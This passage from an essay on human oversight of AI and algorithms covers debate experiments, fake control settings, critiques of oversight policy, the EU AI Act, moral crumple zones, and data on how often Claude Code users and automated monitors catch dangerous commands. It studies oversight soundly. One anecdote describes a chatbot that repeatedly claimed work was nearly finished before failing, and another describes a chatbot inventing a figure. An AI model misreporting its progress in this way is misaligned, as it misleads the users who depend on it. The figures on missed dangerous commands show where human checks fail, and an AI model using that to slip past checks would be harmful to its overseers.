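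The tasks were also short. Michael's sessions averaged about 1,000 words, and Carro's debaters had three turns each. In a large computer program or a month of research, an error could be anywhere, and the honest debater would have to find it before pointing it out. Michael and colleagues also worry that on hard questions both sides might produce arguments too complicated for the judge to follow. Experimenters can't easily test the hardest cases, because they need to know the right answer to score the judge.

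The usual complaint about ecological validity has less force here than for studies of nurses or pilots. Irving and Askell argue that they are doing engineering, so developers can train the judges, dismiss the poor ones and make the real job resemble the experiment. This is a good answer if developers actually do these things. Michael's judges earned an hourly wage, could prolong a debate for a small deduction from their score, and found out after each debate whether they had been right. A contractor with a quota of answers to rate and no feedback would have a different job, and might learn to give the ratings that reviewers tend to accept.

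An ethnographer could find out whether raters do this, and an experimenter could then randomly assign raters to quotas or hourly pay and count how many planted errors they catch. Neither study would reveal much about people who supervise AI agents. A supervisor has to notice that something needs judging when the agent may already be acting, whereas a judge in a debate knows that a decision is due and has two answers to choose from. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes supervising agents as cognitively demanding and says that current designs support it poorly.

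## Does a supervising person control the system?

A person who supervises an AI agent can usually stop it by pressing a key, so they have the power to intervene, which is one of the three senses of control. They may still have little influence on the result if they don't notice when to press the key. They may feel in charge either way, and designers can produce that feeling with very little effort.

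### Two percentiles of control

After describing algorithm aversion, Dietvorst and colleagues looked for a way to overcome it. In experiments published in 2018, they asked people to predict real high school students' percentile ranks on a standardised maths test. Participants learned that a statistical model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Most then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's predictions or their own.

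In the first experiment, 32% of participants chose the model when they could not change its predictions, and 76% chose it when they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles. The second experiment, with 816 participants, varied the size of the allowed adjustment. When participants could change nothing, 47% chose the model. The share was 71% when they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 or 5 percentiles, and 68% when the limit was 2.

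An adjustment of 2 percentiles could add almost nothing to a participant's bonus. The bonus fell by 10 cents for every 5 percentiles of average error, so any average error between 15 and 20 paid the same. Someone who moved every prediction 2 percentiles in the right direction would reduce the average error from 17.5 to 15.5 and earn no more. The adjustment could affect the bonus only if the model did unusually well or badly on the 20 students a participant happened to get.

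People still benefited from the offer, because it persuaded them to use a model that predicted better than they did. In a third experiment, people who had been able to adjust the model also thought it was more accurate. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the result but not necessarily much. The participants' choices fit this conclusion, though people may also just dislike an all-or-nothing decision. The preference isn't specific to machines, since people also liked another participant's predictions better when they could modify them.

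Letting people slightly adjust an algorithm's output can make them accept a bad algorithm as readily as a good one. If a hospital let nurses move each risk score up or down by two points, they might accept an alarm that is worse than their own judgement. The same concern applies to other ways of reducing algorithm aversion. In *Interaction Context is Key*, Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025) combined 89 effect sizes from 32 experiments and found that such methods reduced aversion, with an average effect size of 0.23. Changing the circumstances in which people met the algorithm worked best, with an effect size of 0.55. They recommend testing changes such as telling people how many others found the algorithm useful, which neither makes it more accurate nor gives anyone influence over it.

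### Settings that do nothing

Dietvorst's participants had a little real influence, but some participants in *The illusion of control* (2018) had none. Kristen Vaccaro (not the Vaccaro of the meta-analyses on human-AI teams) and her colleagues studied a social media feed with a slider that supposedly selected posts by popularity. For some people, the slider shuffled the posts at random. People were more satisfied with the feed when they had a slider, whether or not it worked. When the feed did not match their expectations, they often took responsibility themselves.

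A larger study with some of the same researchers found a much smaller effect. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025), 762 Americans browsed a Twitter feed for a minute with a working slider, a fake one, another button or no control. The largest difference in satisfaction between any two groups was about 0.13 points on a 7-point scale, compared with about 1 point in the original study. One possible reason is that the original feed showed only ten posts at a time, so even a slider that shuffled posts let people see more of them and may have been useful.

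About 28% of the people who had the fake slider used it. Using it was associated with a higher estimated probability of feeling in control, 12% rather than 8%. But people chose whether to use it, so those who did may have differed from the rest in ways the analysis did not account for.

In a follow-up with regular Twitter users, people who had a slider tended to feel more in control even if they never touched it, but only those who used it enjoyed the feed more. Hsu and colleagues suggest that the two groups understood the question about control differently. Some may have meant that they could have changed the feed, and others that they had changed it. A questionnaire about control can therefore confuse the power to change a system with actual influence over it, and an overseer needs to distinguish the two.

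*Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* reports 17 experiments with 10,825 people, in which choosing between identical options, such as lottery tickets with the same odds, rarely made people feel more likely to win. Dietvorst's much larger effect may depend on the adjustment being real, however small. Researchers could test this by giving some people a working 2-percentile adjustment and others a fake one.

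### Feeling more capable

Research on the sense of agency usually concerns the feeling of causing a particular event. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied the broader feeling of being able to shape one's own life. In 2025 they interviewed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore, after each had recorded videos of their experiences with AI. Most interviews lasted about two hours and took place at the participant's home or workplace. Google funded the study and employed several of the researchers.

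Most participants said that AI made them more capable, and mistakes seldom discouraged them from using it. Rhonda, a small-business owner, asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It repeatedly reported that the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to do it herself. She kept using it because she felt it had helped her with more important things, such as leaving a religious cult. Sal, a medical student, said "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place" after a chatbot invented a figure in some investment advice.

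Theories of trust based on reliability can explain some of this behaviour, though Beacock and colleagues argue that they can't. Like the nurses in Modesto, Sal relied on a system he didn't trust, but he chose to. Another participant said that a small chance of a minor error was worth taking, which is the engineer's comparison of expected costs in ordinary words.

The researchers also recruited only people who used a chatbot every day. This excluded anyone who had given up after a bad mistake, so the study can't show how often mistakes drive people away. The researchers acknowledge that the gains people described may be partly illusory, and that interviews can't establish what caused them. Some participants felt more capable but also powerless. Elsa, a German actor and writer, said "I can't stop it" about AI's effects on society.

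### The case against relying on overseers

Governments often permit algorithms in serious decisions on condition that a person oversees them. Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, examined 41 such policies. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, a paper first posted in 2021 and published in 2022, Green (2021) argues roughly as follows:

1. Oversight protects people only if the overseer can tell which of the algorithm's outputs are wrong, and corrects those.
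2. Studies give little reason to think that people can do this reliably. They defer to bad advice and override good advice, and explanations don't dependably help.
3. A policy that requires oversight therefore gives a false sense of security and makes a faulty algorithm acceptable without improving it.
4. It also lets the agency and the vendor escape accountability, because a person officially made each decision.

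In 2019, Green and Yiling Chen ran an experiment on the second step, giving people descriptions of defendants awaiting trial, with or without an algorithm's risk score. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the score did not make people's decisions more accurate and in some conditions widened the racial disparity. People apparently started from the score and did not move far from it. Dietvorst's data show a similar effect. People who saw the model's prediction before making their own ended up 8 percentiles away from it on average, compared with 19 for people who had not seen it.

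Green and Chen's participants were not judges, but an AI can mislead experts too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when an AI showed them a wrong answer.

Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that their proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review and approve the plan before the agency adopted the algorithm. This addresses the second step directly, although members of the public may also struggle to judge the evidence. It also can't replace a person who is able to stop an individual bad decision when it happens.

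Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, read the evidence as mixed, since human operators have sometimes caught a system's errors. They ask instead when oversight works, and give four conditions:

- The overseer has causal power, meaning that they can actually change what the system does or what follows from it.
- They know enough about the situation to recognise the risk and what would reduce it.
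- They have enough self-control to stay attentive and carry out what they decide.
- They have fitting intentions, which here means that they want to reduce the risk.

The first condition excludes what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that is broken or an objection that the organisation ignores by default. Adam Hart's objection in Nevada was close to a pseudo-option. The third condition excludes jobs so dull that a normal person's mind would wander, which was Bainbridge's worry about monitoring.

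One design makes better use of the overseer by giving them less to decide. The system draws up a list of possible answers that contains the right one with, say, 95% probability. If the list has only one answer, the system decides by itself. Otherwise, a person chooses from the list. In some tasks this produced more accurate decisions than letting the person choose from every possible answer. But a person who can only choose from the list can't correct the system when the right answer is missing, which may happen in up to 5% of cases.

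Another reply to Green is that overseers may be worth having even if they lower average accuracy. Suppose an algorithm decides 10,000 benefit claims and gets 200 wrong. An official reviews them all, corrects 60 of the 200 errors and mistakenly reverses 98 of the 9,800 correct decisions. The review raises the total number of errors to 238. But if each corrected error would have left a family without food, and each new one is a small overpayment a tenth as serious, the official has prevented 60 units of harm and caused 9.8.

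This is a good reply, but anyone who uses it has to know how many errors the official corrects and how many they introduce, which is the evidence Green wants agencies to produce. His strongest claim is that agencies should have to prove that oversight works. The studies don't show that oversight can never work, and his proposal would allow it wherever an agency had evidence that it does.

### What European law asks

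Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be in a position to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

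Another article requires organisations that use such a system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. High-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring and many medical devices.

The Union has postponed these duties. Under an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, the high-risk rules begin to apply on 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is for systems whose use makes them high-risk, such as recruitment software. The later one is for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, which would probably include a sepsis alarm if the law treats it as a medical device.

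Article 14 covers causal power and knowledge fairly well, but it can do less about self-control. An overseer can be aware of automation bias and still fail to resist it, just as a driver can know she is tired and still miss a red light. The article describes what overseers must be able to do but doesn't set a minimum share of errors that they have to catch. A developer could measure that share by planting known errors among the system's outputs and counting how many the overseers find.

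### Who takes the blame

When oversight fails, the overseer is the most obvious person to blame. Elish, the anthropologist who studied Duke's alarm, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an accident they had little control over. This protects the technology and the organisations behind it, just as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

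One case in Elish's 2019 article is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. A light on the control panel suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. Another instrument seemed to show that there was too much water, so the operators reduced the emergency cooling. More than two hours passed before anyone shut a second valve to stop the leak, and part of the reactor core melted.

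The operators could have shut that valve at any time, but misleading instruments kept them from seeing why they should. Blaming them confuses the power to act with control. The presidential commission that investigated said that the operators' actions had turned a minor incident into a serious accident, but it traced those actions to poor training, unclear procedures and the design of the control room.

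In other accidents, the operator could have seen the danger. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, and that she would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the force of the impact if she had watched the road. The driver was not simply a crumple zone, because she could see the road without special instruments and had a working brake pedal and steering wheel.

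The board also criticised Uber for no longer putting a second person in the car and for doing too little to make sure its drivers paid attention. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She deserved some blame and may also have taken some of Uber's. Elish's idea is more useful for asking who else escaped blame than for deciding whether the operator did anything wrong.

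An experiment could help decide whether the problem was the driver or the job the company designed. Researchers could put other trained drivers through the same shift in a simulator, with their phones in reach, and count how many see the pedestrian in time. If nearly all of them do, the original driver failed at a job that people can do. If few do, the company designed a job that people can't do reliably, and the next driver would probably fail too.

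Sometimes nobody is blamed. In India, shops that distribute subsidised food check customers' identities against Aadhaar, the national biometric database. When the check fails, a family that is entitled to food may get none. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says that in one such case no identifiable person bore effective responsibility for the refusal. A rule that names an overseer would at least give the family someone to complain to, but unless that person could release the food, they would only be a crumple zone, taking the blame for a refusal they could not reverse.

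### Twenty per cent, then forty

Data on software developers show how people supervise an AI system outside experiments. Claude Code, a program from the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs code on a developer's computer. By default, it used to ask the user to approve each action, but users could turn on automatic approval. In February 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of millions of interactions with its systems. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users had all actions approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had used the program about 750 times.

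Experienced users also interrupted the program more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work the program does before handing back to the user.) Anthropic explains that new users approve each step in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the program run and step in when something goes wrong. Its report, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which The Greek Courier reposted, says that the gradual rise in automatic approval suggests "a steady accumulation of trust". Digital Watch's headline, *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, states this suggestion as fact.

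Trust is one explanation. Habit may also lead users to stop reading the requests, cautious users may leave, and experienced users may give the program different tasks. Anthropic adds that some people may be changing the settings to suit themselves as they get to know the product.

The figures could double without anyone changing their behaviour. Suppose that 1,000 people start using the program. Of these, 200 are delegators, who use automatic approval in 60% of their sessions, and 800 are checkers, who use it in 10%. If the delegators are more likely to become heavy users, the average rises anyway:

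| | New users | Reach 750 sessions | Sessions with automatic approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegators | 200 | 60 | 60% |
| Checkers | 800 | 40 | 10% |
| Average for new users | | | 20% |
| Average for those who reach 750 sessions | | | 40% |

These numbers are invented, but the experienced users in Anthropic's data must have been unusual. The data on automatic approval cover only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the following February had to average about five a day, including weekends.

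A human factors engineer would first ask how many harmful and how many harmless actions users stopped, which the interruption rate doesn't show. Only 32% of interruptions were to supply missing context or a correction. If that share also holds for experienced users, they did so in about 3% of turns. The comparison with new users is also uneven, because rejecting a request for approval is another way to intervene. Users overall later rejected about 3% of such requests. If a new user's turn contained ten requests and each had a 3% chance of rejection, the user would reject at least one in about 26% of turns. New users may therefore intervene more often than experienced ones.

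Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) has better evidence on whether users catch dangerous actions. The company paid for a study in which 1,053 professional testers worked in a test environment and received one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary requests. Only 143 of them (13.6%) rejected it. An automated check, in which a model reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands. Every tester could have rejected the dangerous command, but few did, as Green would predict.

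The company published this while arguing for a new product setting. The testers had none of their own code at risk, so developers at work may be more careful. The post also doesn't report how many harmless commands the automated check blocks, which an engineer would need to know before choosing between the two.

Social psychologists would look at how the testers' behaviour changed during a session. Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This drop fits habit better than trust, because people had no obvious reason to trust the program more after an hour of routine commands than after ten minutes. Another possible explanation is that the testers who reached 50 requests were the ones who clicked fastest, unless the researchers chose the position of the dangerous command at random. Ordinary users approve 97% of requests,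 which proves little because most requests are harmless. But they reject 39% of the plans the program proposes before starting work. Some of those rejections are probably matters of taste, but they show that the same people do object when the question seems worth answering.

The program's own behaviour also affects how often people step in. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask a question more often than people interrupted it. A program that asks at the right moment gives the user less reason to interrupt, so a researcher in human-robot interaction would treat the interruption rate as depending on both the user and the program. They would also record what users do while the program runs, because someone who watches every line and someone who has left the room both count as not interrupting.

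An anthropologist would ask what happens to the code afterwards. At some companies that use the program, engineers review the finished code before they accept it. A developer there may approve every command automatically because a colleague will check the result, so control has moved to a later stage. The developer may not decide the permissions either, since administrators can choose the setting for a whole company. By June 2026, 5% of active users of one version had written a rule that lets the program run any command. A developer may feel fully in charge when writing such a rule, although it removes most of their chances to object.

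| Explanation | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Learned trust | The same person approves more after the program does well and less after it makes a costly mistake |
| Habit | Approvals become faster and people miss more planted errors as requests add up, whatever the program's record |
| Different people stay | Those who become heavy users already approved more in their first sessions, and individuals hardly change |
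| Different tasks | The rise disappears when one compares the same kind of task in early and late sessions |

Anthropic could test the last two explanations with records it presumably already has, by following the same people from their first session and sorting their work by type and risk. A later Anthropic study drew on about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people. An average of fewer than two sessions per person is enough to compare tasks but not to track how individuals change, so the company would need more sessions per person from a smaller group.

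Separating trust from habit would take an experiment. Researchers could randomly assign developers to see every request or only the risky ones, ask them regularly how much they trust the program, and plant a few harmless imitations of dangerous commands. If habit makes developers miss dangerous commands, those who see fewer requests should catch more of the planted ones, even if they trust the program just as much. Researchers could also hold some developers accountable for what they approve, since accountability for accuracy made the students in Skitka's study check their gauges.

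The records are harder to interpret from August 14, 2026, when Anthropic began making the automated check the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. A user who never approves anything by hand may just not have changed the setting.
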